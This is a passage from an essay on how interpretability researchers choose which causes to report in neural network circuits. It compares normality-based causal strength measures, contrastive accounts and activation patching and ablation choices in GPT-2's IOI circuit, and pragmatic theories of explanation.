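The account may fit even everyday judgement less well than it was meant to. *Following the FAD* compares it with untrained people's judgements of several variations on a simple scenario and reports that the two don't match. The proposed repair draws on the view that ordinary causal statements partly express judgements about responsibility. An attention head isn't responsible for anything, so this repair wouldn't help with networks.

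### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues offer a number where Halpern and Hitchcock offer a ranking. They imagine someone judging whether C caused an outcome by running through alternatives:

1. Imagine C as present or absent. The more normal it is for C to be present, the more often one imagines it that way.
2. If C is absent, keep the other causes as they actually were and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests necessity.
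3. If C is present, let the other causes vary as they normally would and check whether the outcome still occurs. This tests sufficiency.
4. Repeat many times and take the share of checks that C passes.

With enough repetitions the share settles at

strength = P(C=0) × necessity + P(C=1) × sufficiency

where P(C=1) is how normal it is for C to be present and P(C=0) is 1 − P(C=1). Icard and colleagues did not test whether people really sample alternatives in this way, only whether their judgements fit the formula.

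Both tests resemble experiments used in interpretability. Noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency, but denoising does so only against the background of one reference prompt, while the measure averages over all the backgrounds that normally arise. Researchers usually choose one of the two experiments or report them separately. The measure combines them, with weights determined by how often the component is active.

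Suppose two components, C and A, switch on and off independently. C is on for 10 per cent of inputs and A for 90 per cent, and both are on for the prompt that a researcher wants to explain. If the behaviour needs both components, each has a necessity of 1, but C has a sufficiency of 0.9 and A has a sufficiency of 0.1, because each is sufficient only when the other is on. If either component is enough to produce the behaviour, each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1.

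| | C, active on 10 per cent | A, active on 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19 |
| Either enough | 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 |

The formula reproduces both patterns in people's ratings. When the behaviour needs both components, the rare one scores higher by the difference between their frequencies, which is 0.80 here. When either component is enough, the common one scores higher by the same amount.

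Noising on this prompt can't distinguish the two components, just as it couldn't in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. Averaging over more text doesn't always help, because when the behaviour needs both components, ablating either C or A does damage on exactly the same inputs, the 9 per cent on which both are active. How often each component is active therefore distinguishes them where ablation alone doesn't.

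An older and simpler measure also breaks the tie. It scores a component by the probability of the outcome when the component is present minus the probability when it is absent. C scores 0.90 and A scores 0.10 when both are needed, and the scores swap when either is enough, so the order matches the newer measure's in both cases. Icard and colleagues reject the simpler measure as an account of human judgement because C's score depends only on how common A is, while people's ratings of Billy change with Billy's own conduct. A researcher who only wants to know which of two components to name could use it just as well.

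Neither measure settles how many components to name. Suppose a behaviour needs n independent components, and component i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs. Its strength is

1 − pᵢ + p₁p₂…pₙ

The last term is the same for every component, so the measure just ranks them from rarest to most common. Researchers still have to decide where in the ranking to stop, as they do with attribution scores.

### What could be normal for a component

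How often C and A are active, which was taken as known in the worked example, depends on which inputs one counts. There are at least two reasonable choices.

One standard for what is normal is the model's training text. By that standard, a component that responds to arithmetic is abnormal, because most text contains no arithmetic, and a component that tracks grammar is normal. When a behaviour needs both, this measure ranks the arithmetic component higher, which suits a researcher who wants to know what is distinctive about the behaviour.

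The other choice is the set of prompts used to study the task. Suppose C is a learned feature that indicates that the prompt is a maths problem. It may be active on only 10 per cent of the training text, but it is active on every prompt in a set of maths problems. If A is still active on 90 per cent of the prompts and the behaviour needs both, the scores become

C: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.90 = 0.90

A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.00

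The order has reversed, although the network, the prompt being explained and every patching effect on that prompt have not changed. The order also reverses in the case where either component is enough, with C now scoring 1.00 and A scoring 0.90.

Researchers already make this choice informally. Ameisen and colleagues left features for "this is a maths problem" out of many of their attribution graph diagrams because they considered them necessary but boring. These features are boring only when the comparison is with other maths problems. They are among the more unusual features across the training text as a whole, so a measure based on that text would rank them highly. Mean ablation also relies on a set of task-like inputs, since ablating a component has an effect only where its output differs from its average over that set.

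Another drawback of counting over the task's prompts is that researchers often write them to a common pattern. In IOI, for example, every sentence introduces two names and repeats one. Components that do the same job on every such sentence are active close to 100 per cent of the time. If the behaviour needs all of them, they all score close to 1, so the measure can't be used to choose among them.

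Either way of counting requires a component to be on or off. Learned features nearly meet this requirement, because most of them are inactive on any given input, but every attention head adds something at every position. A researcher would have to set a threshold on a name mover's output, or on its attention to names, to say what percentage of inputs it is active on, and the percentage would depend on the threshold. Icard and colleagues worked only with two-valued causes and left other kinds to future research.

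A third possible meaning of "normal" is prescriptive. A heart that stops beating is abnormal because pumping blood is its function. Icard and colleagues say that psychologists have studied such norms of proper functioning less than moral rules. These norms seem to suit machines. A component's function would be whatever it does that led training to preserve it, and the component would be abnormal when it fails to do this or does something else.

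Reporting what departs from the normal works best when the outcome is a mistake. If a model answers one IOI sentence wrongly, and a head that nearly always attends to the right name attends to the wrong one, it is natural to report that head. The approach is less useful when the model behaves correctly. Training adjusts the whole network to predict text better, and nobody specifies what each head should do. Wang and colleagues could only guess that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions. If they guessed right, those heads are working normally when they lower the score of the right answer. But if the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training, they may have no function to depart from. In the third pen story, the prescriptive norm mattered more to people than the statistical one, and the prescriptive norm is also the one researchers would find hardest to establish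 for a component.

### Urns and blocked balls

The evidence for the Icard measure comes mostly from outcomes with two causes. The measure correctly made a new prediction, that abnormal causes get lower ratings when either cause is enough for the outcome. This is stronger evidence than its fit to the older experiments, which Icard and colleagues designed it to match. But circuits have many more than two parts, and Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, found that the measure can fail with just three causes.

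In the experiment's game, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. Each urn holds 20 balls, with 1 coloured ball in the first, 10 in the second and 19 in the third. Participants played ten rounds to get a sense of the odds, then watched someone else win and rated from 1 to 9 how far that player won because of each coloured draw. One group saw the player draw three coloured balls. Another group saw the player draw the only black ball in the third urn and win with coloured balls from the first two.

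Quillien and Lucas propose a rival account, in which people imagine other ways the round could have gone, keeping fairly close to what happened, and judge a draw by how strongly it correlates with winning across those imagined rounds. In each imagined round, each draw stays as it was with probability s, and otherwise the player draws again from that urn. A value of 0.73 for s best fitted their experiments. The table compares the average ratings with each formula's scores. For the Icard measure, a draw's sufficiency is the chance of winning if that ball is coloured and the player redraws the other two.

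| Player's draws | Urn | People's rating | Icard measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coloured | 1 of 20 | 5.52 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Three coloured | 10 of 20 | 6.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Three coloured | 19 of 20 | 5.12 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Third ball black | 1 of 20 | 7.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Third ball black | 10 of 20 | 6.36 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

When all three balls were coloured, the player would still have won without any one of them. Necessity is then 0, and the Icard measure reduces to frequency times sufficiency. The measure ranks the third urn narrowly first, but people rated it lowest, though not significantly lower than the first urn. They rated the middle urn highest. Quillien and Lucas explain this by saying that people imagine many rounds in which the first urn gives a black ball and the third a coloured one, so the middle draw decides the game. When the third ball was black,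 the player needed both of the others, and people favoured the rarest draw instead. The two groups played the same game with the same odds and differed only in the round they watched.

A smaller study with 37 participants used four urns, two with 1 coloured ball in 10 and two with 9 in 10. The player needed three coloured balls and drew four, so no single draw was necessary. People rated the rare draws higher, at 6.45 against 5.35, whereas the Icard measure scores them lower, at about 0.08 against 0.15. Quillien and Lucas also point to earlier experiments in which either of two causes was enough, and people rated a cause higher if the other was improbable. The Icard measure cannot account for this, because C's score in such cases is P(C=1), which does not depend on the other cause.

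Woodward disputes that the three-urn results count against the measure. He treats the win as having three possible routes, one for each pair of urns, and applies the measure in two steps. First, any one route is enough to win, so the most common route, the middle and third urns together, should rank highest. Second, that route needs both of its draws, so the rarer draw, from the middle urn, should rank higher. This matches people's answers, and the method also works for the four urns.

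Applying the Icard measure in two steps gives the wrong answer on another of Quillien and Lucas's games. Here the player needs at least one orange ball and at least one purple one. The orange urn gives a coloured ball 95 per cent of the time, one purple urn 90 per cent and the other purple urn 5 per cent. The player draws a coloured ball from all three. The most likely way to win combines the orange urn with the 90 per cent purple urn, and the two steps pick the purple draw because it is the less likely of that pair. But people rated the orange draw highest, at 7.44, and gave that purple draw 6.17. Without the two steps, the Icard measure gets this order right, and across the game's two conditions it fitted the ratings slightly better than Quillien and Lucas's own model did. Each way of applying the measure therefore fails on a game that the other gets right.

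The measure also fails in one case with only two causes. *Expectations affect physical causation judgments* (Gerstenberg and Icard, 2020) replaced the stories about people with animations of moving balls, to check that the earlier results didn't depend on agents who break rules. Two balls, A and B, roll towards a third, E, which may go through a gate. Two blockers sometimes stop A or B and sometimes let them pass, and one blocks more often than the other. In some animations E needs a push from both balls to go through, and in others one push is enough. Viewers then choose whether A or B better explains what happened to E.

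When both balls got past their blockers, the results matched the earlier ones. If E needed both pushes, viewers overwhelmingly chose the ball that usually gets stopped, and if one was enough, they chose the ball that usually gets through. The exception was when E needed both pushes and the blockers stopped both balls. Stopping either ball was enough to keep E from the gate, so, as Woodward explains, the measure should select the ball that usually gets stopped, but viewers chose each ball half the time. When a model fails to produce a behaviour that needs two components, and neither was active, the measure attributes the failure to the one that is usually inactive, and people's judgements don't support that.

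A poor fit to people's judgements would not by itself make the measure a bad guide for researchers, since the influence of norms on those judgements could be a bias. But the measure's main support is that it matches people's judgements, and the match is worst where several causes can substitute for one another, which is common in networks.

### Causal claims that do not depend on frequency

Woodward's more general objection is that many causal judgements shouldn't depend on how often the cause occurs. Coulomb's law gives the force between two electric charges from their sizes and the distance between them, regardless of how often charges of those sizes are that far apart. A poison that kills most people who swallow it is just as deadly if hardly anyone does. If someone has swallowed it and died, the poison caused that death, however common such poisonings are. People value such causal claims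 because they can apply them to new situations where the cause is rarer or more common.

Many claims in circuit research are like this. Wang and colleagues wrote that S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Adding a million sentences without names to the dataset would make the relevant inputs rarer, but the heads would still do the same thing on an IOI sentence. A strength score that depended on the dataset would be a poor summary of that finding, because two laboratories studying the same model on different text would report different strengths for the same mechanism.

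Normality is also irrelevant to some judgements about single events. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw is the cause, no matter who throws rocks more often. Woodward cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions in which people gave the first cause the highest possible rating and the second the lowest, whatever the frequencies. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which take over when a researcher removes the name movers, are more like Billy than like the second person in the room with the motion detector. If the question is what produced the answer on an ordinary run, there is little reason to include them in the circuit, regardless of frequency.

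Woodward concludes that selecting causes is a way of answering one kind of causal question among several. The experiments on normality were all about why a particular thing happened, and he leaves open how far the same patterns extend to general causal claims. A researcher who asks why a model got one prompt wrong is also asking about a particular event, and can look for the component that behaved unusually. But a circuit for IOI is meant to explain something the model does correctly 99 per cent of the time, which may involve nothing abnormal to report.

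## Reporting what differs from a chosen alternative

A model that completes an IOI sentence with "Mary" is working normally, but people can still ask why it outputs "Mary" rather than "John". On the contrastive view of explanation, every why-question compares what happened with some alternative. The causes to report are those that differ between the two cases, and whatever the cases share is background. For example, if lightning sets a forest on fire and someone asks why it is burning now but wasn't a day earlier, the explanation is the lightning, because the oxygen and dry leaves were there on both days.

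People often leave the alternative unstated when they ask why something happened. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes this idea from the psychologist Denis Hilton and illustrates it with a vehicle that drove down road A. People who ask why it did so usually mean why it didn't take another route. If another route would have taken longer, the answer is that road A saved time. The philosopher Peter Lipton further required that the answer contrast the causes of what happened with the absence of corresponding causes of the alternative. This condition partly inspired the definitions in *Why this and not that?* (2025).

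According to Franklin-Hall, Germund Hesslow suggested in 1988 that causal selection depends on an object of comparison, and Jonathan Schaffer proposed in 2012 that causes and effects both come with alternatives. On Schaffer's account, for example, lightning rather than a clear sky caused a fire rather than no fire. Activation patching also needs both alternatives. For the cause, the alternative to the component's actual value is the value from the reference prompt, and for the effect, the alternative to the model's actual answer is the second name in the logit difference.

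### The same fly in two populations

Kenneth Waters (2007) compares the case with a whole population. As Franklin-Hall presents it, Waters first lists every factor that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. He then places the case in an actual population whose members differ in the outcome, and keeps only the factors whose variation accounts for at least part of that difference. He calls these the actual difference makers.

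Suppose a fruit fly has red eyes and the genotype (C, pr), and that both genotype and temperature affect eye colour. In one population, all the flies grew up at the same temperature, but some have the genotype (C, pr) and red eyes, and others have (pr, pr) and purple eyes. These flies differ in genotype, so genotype explains the fly's red eyes. In a second population, every fly has the genotype (C, pr), but they grew up at different temperatures and their eye colours differ. Temperature now explains the fly's red eyes, even though the fly and its biology are the same as before.

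Michael Strevens (2008) gets the same result without a population. He gives each explanation a framework, a set of true facts that are taken for granted. Either genotype or temperature can explain the red eyes, with the other placed in the framework. Scientists sometimes state the framework in their question, as when biologists ask why some people suffer brain or liver damage given that they have been exposed to lead. Strevens counts a fact in the framework as neither a cause of the outcome nor irrelevant to it, because its role isn't assessed in that explanation. The heads that handle grammar in an IOI sentence fit this description well, so researchers who omit them from a circuit aren't claiming that the model could work without them.

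Waters prefers to say that genotype explains the difference in eye colour across the population, not the redness of one fly. Similarly, patching explains why a model's output differs between two prompts. Saying that the result explains the output on one of those prompts is a further claim.

### Patching compares two prompts

If a component has the same value on the clean prompt and the reference prompt, overwriting one value with the other changes nothing, so the component's patching effect is exactly zero, however much the model depends on it.

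Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares this with deleting the component. He studies an idealised model in which contributions simply add up:

score(x) = base(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

Here αᵢ(x) is the level of component i on prompt x, and βᵢ is how much each unit of it adds to the score. The two interventions on prompt B then have these effects:

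patching component i from A into B: βᵢ[αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)]

deleting component i on B: −βᵢαᵢ(B)

Patching measures how much the component's level differs between the prompts, and deletion measures the level itself. With β = 1, a component at level 5 on both prompts has a patching effect of 0, but deleting it lowers the score by 5.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Khemais constructs a case with two or more components, each with β = 1, a level of 1 on A and a level of −0.5 on B. The score on B is −1, and the model changes its answer if the score rises above zero. Patching any one component adds 1.5 to the score, which changes the answer, but deleting it adds only 0.5, which doesn't. A researcher who patches would conclude that each component can decide the answer, while one who deletes would conclude that the model doesn't need any of them. In real networks, later components respond to earlier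 ones, so effects may not simply add, but patching a component that has the same value on A and B has no effect in any network.

### One prompt against three references

The IOI circuit shows how much depends on the choice of reference. The clean prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the three references are:

1. Names swapped: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"
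2. Three distinct names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to"
3. An unrelated sentence: "The old bridge over the river had no lights for most of the last"

Suppose a researcher puts values from one of these into the clean run, which is noising. The published roles of the heads suggest which of them the experiment could reveal:

| Heads | Names swapped | Three distinct names | Unrelated sentence |
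|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate-token and induction | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| S-inhibition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name movers and negative name movers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup name movers | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Heads for grammar, outside the circuit | No | No | Yes |

The "No" for previous-token heads is exact. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a component's value at one position can't depend on later words. The clean and swapped prompts share their first nine tokens, so every component has the same value at those positions in both. Previous-token heads do their work at one of those positions, just after the first "John". Swapping the second name therefore can't reveal that work, even though the published circuit depends on it.

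Duplicate-token and induction heads get "Partly" because the swap changes which name repeats, but a name still repeats in both prompts. The prompt with three distinct names differs both in whether a name repeats and in which one does. The unrelated sentence differs in nearly every respect, so comparing against it would also pick out heads that track grammar or recognise names, with no way to tell them from heads specific to IOI. Backup heads contribute little on any of these prompts while the name movers are working.

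Zhang and Nanda tested the first two references in 2023, but in the denoising direction, putting clean values into the reference run. With the logit difference as the score, they detected these heads:

| Heads | Names swapped | Three distinct names |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.5 | None |
| S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | None |
| Name movers | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |

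Only three of the nine heads appear in both columns. A researcher who used only the second reference would find every name mover but none of the heads that direct them.

The S-inhibition heads must be absent for another reason, since they do differ between the clean prompt and the second reference. Their clean output turns attention away from the repeated name. In a sentence about Alice and Bob, this can at most make the model favour Alice over Bob, and it hardly affects the logits of "Mary" and "John". Only heads that write the names themselves can bring "Mary" back. With the swapped reference, Mary and John are both still in the sentence, and restoring all the S-inhibition heads together recovered the whole logit difference (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery). The result therefore depends on which prompt the rest of the model runs on as well as on the contrast, and the researcher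 needs to specify both.

### Ablations as contrasts

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argued that the ablation used to test a circuit partly determines the task the circuit has to perform. The set of prompts used for a mean ablation plays the same role as Waters's population of flies, since the ablation removes only what varies across the set. Averaging over IOI sentences holds their grammar fixed, unlike averaging over ordinary web text.

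*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) expresses this by splitting a head's output into two parts:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

The first part, μ, is the head's average output over a reference set, and δ(x) is its output on prompt x minus that average. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), while zero ablation removes both. In an invented example, head X outputs 5 on the clean prompt, 3 on the reference prompt and 4 on average, and head Y always outputs 4. Each unit of output adds 1 to the logit difference.

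| Ablation | What the head's output is compared with | Loss from ablating X | Loss from ablating Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No output at all | 5 | 4 |
| Mean | Its average over a set of prompts | 1 | 0 |
| Resample | Its output on one other prompt | 2 | 0 |

The two heads are about equally important under zero ablation, but Y has no effect under the other two ablations. Whether an explanation should include components like Y is a separate dispute.

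Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in 2024, replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model least. That constant is the alternative, so the measured loss is what the model gains from letting the component respond to its input. Li and Janson prefer this constant partly because it is the same for every example, but a researcher still has to choose the population of examples used to find it.

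Adding random noise to the words gives another comparison, between a readable prompt and a garbled one. Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name in clean prompts. With noise added to the second "John", they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference. When the task was to complete a range of dates with a later year, noise and word replacement each detected several heads, but only three of the ten appeared under both.

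### Experiments on the choice of contrast

Later studies have measured the same sensitivity with newer models and methods. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG on the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying only the replacement value. They measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

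| Replacement value | Edges in circuit | Edges shared with first circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 28 | 28 | 0.19 |
| Value from the reference prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Separate average at each position | 33 | 14 | 0.41 |

The 16-edge circuit lies entirely inside the 28-edge one and matches the model almost as often. A broader comparison could easily explain the 12 extra edges, since an average can differ from the clean value in ways that a closely matched prompt does not. The third circuit is harder to reconcile with the others because it shares only half of the first circuit's edges and is much less faithful.

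On subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the choice between an average and a reference prompt made little difference. One circuit had 24 edges, and the other had the same 24 plus one more. This is weak evidence of stability because both circuits gave a different answer from the model on about three quarters of inputs. Méloux and colleagues also found that changing the strength of the noise in GPT-2 small changed the circuit. They describe varying the noise as changing the experimental question, since the components that carry the effect of a small disturbance needn't carry the effect of a large one.

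In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues used attribution patching to find circuits with three kinds of replacement value, then compared the circuits. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the circuit's distance from the model's behaviour (CMD) was 0.03 with reference prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal ablation. On Qwen-2.5, the three distances were similar, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. The test used reference prompts, so it favoured circuits found in the same way. The gap on GPT-2 small shows that a circuit for one contrast can do badly on another, but it doesn't show that reference prompts are the right choice in general.

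The choice of reference can even reverse a comparison between two models. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied multiple-choice questions with options such as "(A) white" and "(B) grey". They used one kind of reference that moved the correct letter and another that moved the correct content. They then took the residual stream at the end of an option in the clean prompt and copied it to the option with the same letter in the reference prompt. The table gives the share of the clean answer's logit that this restored:

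| Model | Correct letter moved | Correct content moved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.91 |

With the first reference, the patched state looks almost sufficient for Llama's answer, and more so than for Qwen's. With the second, it looks nearly sufficient for Qwen's answer but far from sufficient for Llama's. Some of Llama's drop may come from the patch itself. Wong and colleagues suggest that overwriting the whole vector creates a mismatch with the surrounding text. When they patched only the direction that tracks whether an option is correct, Llama still scored 0.75.

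Not every result is so sensitive. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Performance on those problems fell by 41 per cent with zero ablation and 36 per cent with mean ablation, and performance on arithmetic fell by 60 and 55 per cent. These differences are within the variation between samples. But both tests used the same fixed list of heads, so the experiment doesn't show that a search using mean ablation would have produced that list. *Thinking Sparks!* gives some reason to doubt that it would, because mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads in its preliminary experiments.

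### What a stated contrast settles

Many of these disagreements disappear once researchers state the contrast behind each result. Zhang and Nanda's two lists of heads are compatible, just as the genotype and temperature explanations are in the fly example. One list contains heads that restore "Mary" when the model has marked the wrong name as repeated, and the other contains heads that restore "Mary" when the sentence no longer mentions her. For a given model, pair of prompts, score and direction of patching, each component's effect is a matter of fact. Researchers can check it by repeating the experiment, even if they disagree about what is normal for a head or which causes are interesting.

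This is an advantage over the answers based on size and normality. Unlike the smallest-set rule, a contrast separates causes from background, because it holds some facts fixed. A contrast also works when the model behaves correctly, and it applies to attention heads without anyone deciding when a head counts as active. Miller and colleagues similarly declined to recommend a single correct ablation. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method, so the researchers may have been answering different questions that they described in the same way.

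Researchers can also use several contrasts on purpose. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes altering different parts of a reasoning problem, such as the facts or the definitions of the rules, to find heads with different roles. A single reference that changed every part at once would not separate those roles. MIB instead fixes the reference for every prompt so that competing methods are tested on the same contrast.

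Franklin-Hall objects that accounts which select causes by contrast leave the selection to whoever chooses the contrast. Even when people agree on the contrast, a finding about one pair of prompts may not hold for the whole task. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for edges in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect often varied from input to input by about half its average. A general claim about IOI therefore depends on the mix of prompt pairs as well as the kind of contrast.

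The other limit is that many components differ between even the most closely matched prompts. The IOI prompt has 14 tokens, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, which together produce 2,184 outputs across the prompt. Swapping the second name doesn't change the 1,404 outputs at the first nine positions, so the contrast rules them out without a threshold. The other 780 can all differ. Zhang and Nanda narrowed these to seven heads with a two-standard-deviation threshold, the same kind of cut-off that the smallest-set rule needs.

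Some of the remaining components differ only because others do. The S-inhibition heads give different outputs on the two prompts, which makes the name movers attend to different names. Both groups are correct answers to "why Mary rather than John?", at different stages of the computation, and a researcher who wants to report only one has to say which stage matters. This problem doesn't arise in the fly example because only one factor varies in each population. If genotype and temperature both varied and both affected eye colour, both would count as causes to report on Waters's account.

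One way to shorten the list is to combine the contrast with a preference for small explanations. *Why this and not that?* does this for logical formulas. It defines an explanation as one formula that describes what the two cases share and two that describe how they differ. The shared formula must guarantee the actual outcome when combined with one of these two, and the alternative outcome when combined with the other. The three formulas must also have the smallest total size that meets these conditions. In Khemais's example, the same preference would favour naming a single component, since patching any one of them changes the answer. But the components have identical levels and effects, so neither the contrast nor the preference for small explanations gives a reason to name one over another.

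## Reporting what serves the purpose of the explanation

Specifying a contrast can still leave several correct answers, as it does with the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. A researcher who wants to change the model's answer, or to catch a wrong answer before the model gives it, may have a reason to report only one of these groups. On a pragmatic theory of explanation, an explanation's intended use determines which causes belong in it.

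The best-known pragmatic theory is Bas van Fraassen's from 1980, and *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) builds on it. Van Fraassen accepts that every why-question has a contrast, and adds that context also determines what counts as relevant to the answer. He illustrates relevance with an example from an earlier philosopher, Hanson, about a road death. A doctor explains the death by haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by faulty brakes, and a town planner by the tall shrubs at the bend.

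Critics replied that van Fraassen never says what makes a fact relevant, so anything could explain anything if relevance is defined to suit. Harding and colleagues avoid this by requiring every explanation to name a cause. On their account, the four professionals describe parts of a single causal story, and each picks the part that their audience can use. Their professions matter only because they indicate who the audience is. If the doctor saw the crash and a court asks her whether the driver was distracted, she shouldn't answer by describing the haemorrhage.

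Van Fraassen also proposed a test for comparing answers, in which one answer is better than another if knowing it makes the other uninformative about the outcome. Harding and colleagues object that this always favours the last cause in a chain. If the S-inhibition heads affect the model's output only by redirecting the name movers, the name movers would be the better answer whatever the researcher's purpose.

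### The cause most worth changing

Hitchcock and Knobe propose a more definite purpose in *Cause and Norm*. Causal structure includes everything that someone could change to get a different outcome, and people single out the causes that someone *should* change. A student who fails a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful for her to think about how much she drank the night before. In the story of the missing pens, stopping the assistant would have worked as well as stopping the professor, but making the professor obey the rule seems the more suitable remedy, and people name the professor as the cause.

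Hitchcock and Knobe claim that the ordinary habits of causal judgement are worth having because they tend to lead to good targets for intervention, even if people don't ask themselves where to intervene before they name a cause. *Looking back to plan ahead* describes how this could work: by repeatedly judging what caused an outcome in past cases, people gradually learn which actions generally bring it about.

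Woodward explains the reasoning for causes that differ in frequency. Dry leaves are usually present anyway, while lit matches are rare, so someone who wants a fire should supply the match. Someone who wants to prevent a fire can remove either, because the fire needs both. Suppose instead that either of two diseases is enough to kill, and that one is common and the other rare. Preventing the common one saves more lives, while someone who wanted to cause a death could use either. The match and the common disease are each at least as good a target as the alternative for both goals, so people could sensibly pick them without knowing the goal. These choices match people's judgements in the normality experiments.

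The intervention account and the Icard measure select different causes when a malnourished patient dies of an infection. Many different infections could have killed the patient, each less common than malnutrition, and the Icard measure selects the one that did, as coroners probably would. The intervention account selects malnutrition, because treating it would have protected the patient against all of the infections. Woodward knows of no experiments on such cases, but he thinks there is a good argument for naming malnutrition even if most people wouldn't.

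How easily someone can change a cause matters too. Lightning is rare, like a lit match, but hard to supply. Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, in *Do as I explain*, tested whether people's explanations depend on what the listener can do. Their 590 participants played a game with two switches, one that came on 80 per cent of the time and one that came on 20 per cent of the time. In some rounds the team scored only if both switches came on, and in others one was enough. For some teams scoring meant winning a point, and for others it meant losing one. After a round in which both switches came on, a teammate who didn't know the odds asked why the team had scored. The teammate could then change one switch for the next round. When scoring took both switches, the chances of a good result were:

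| Goal | What the teammate can do | Change the rare switch | Change the common switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a point | Turn a switch on | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Win a point | Raise its chance by 20 percentage points | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Win a point | Set its chance to 90 per cent | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Avoid losing a point | Turn a switch off | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Avoid losing a point | Lower its chance by 20 percentage points | 1.00 | 0.88 |
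| Avoid losing a point | Set its chance to 10 per cent | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The last row is an exception to Woodward's reasoning that, when an outcome needs both causes, the rare one is never the worse target. The rare switch is already off 80 per cent of the time, so setting its chance of being on to 10 per cent achieves little. The best target therefore depends on the tool as well as the goal and the frequencies.

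In their explanations, people tended to name the switch that was best to change. They also said "both explanations are equally good" more often than they declined to choose when picking a switch for themselves. Kirfel and colleagues interpret this as a concern for accuracy, since both switches were causes. A model that combined accuracy with usefulness correlated with people's explanations at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for usefulness alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone. Participants knew exactly what the listener wanted and could do, so the experiment is good evidence that people adapt explanations to a known purpose, but weaker evidence about what they do when they have to guess it.

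### Deriving the selection from a conversation

Harding and colleagues turn the idea into a general model of a speaker answering a listener. In their example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought, and Bob asks Alice why.

1. *The listener's uncertainty.* Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which of them leads to fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough.
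2. *The literal update.* "Because of X" is true in every possibility where X is a cause of the fire. Bob discards the possibilities in which Alice's reply is false and rescales the rest:

 P(possibility | reply) ∝ prior(possibility) × (1 if the reply is true there, 0 if not)

3. *The listener's action.* Bob compares his available actions by their expected reward under his new beliefs, and tends to take the best one.
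4. *The speaker's choice.* Alice, who knows the truth, works out what Bob would do after each reply and favours the reply with the highest value:

 value(reply) = Σ P(Bob takes action a | reply) × reward(a) − cost(reply)

The cost covers the effort of producing and understanding the reply. It can make a short explanation better than a complete one.

Suppose the fire needed both causes, and Bob is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are equally informative, since each rules out one possibility, but the first is more useful to him. Replacing the roof has a reward of 0. Keeping it has an expected reward of −1 if Bob hears about the thatch, but only −1/3 if he hears about the drought. Alice should therefore mention the thatch, because it gives him a stronger reason to replace the roof.

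A speaker often has no idea what the listener will do with an explanation. Harding and colleagues use a "manipulation game" to stand in for the listener's unknown purpose. The listener, Bob, faces a new case, drawn at the usual frequencies, and picks one factor to change. He scores a point if changing it would change whether there is a fire. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of houses have thatch and that there is a drought 90 per cent of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the thatch makes a difference whenever there is a drought, for an average score of 0.90, while changing the drought scores 0.10. If either is enough, the scores are reversed, because changing the thatch makes a difference only when there is no drought.

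In the model, Bob tends to change whichever factor Alice names, so she should name the rare cause when a fire needs both causes and the common cause when either is enough. The normality experiments found the same pattern, and Harding and colleagues get it without a rule that favours abnormal causes. Frequencies matter in the model only because they affect how useful each reply is.

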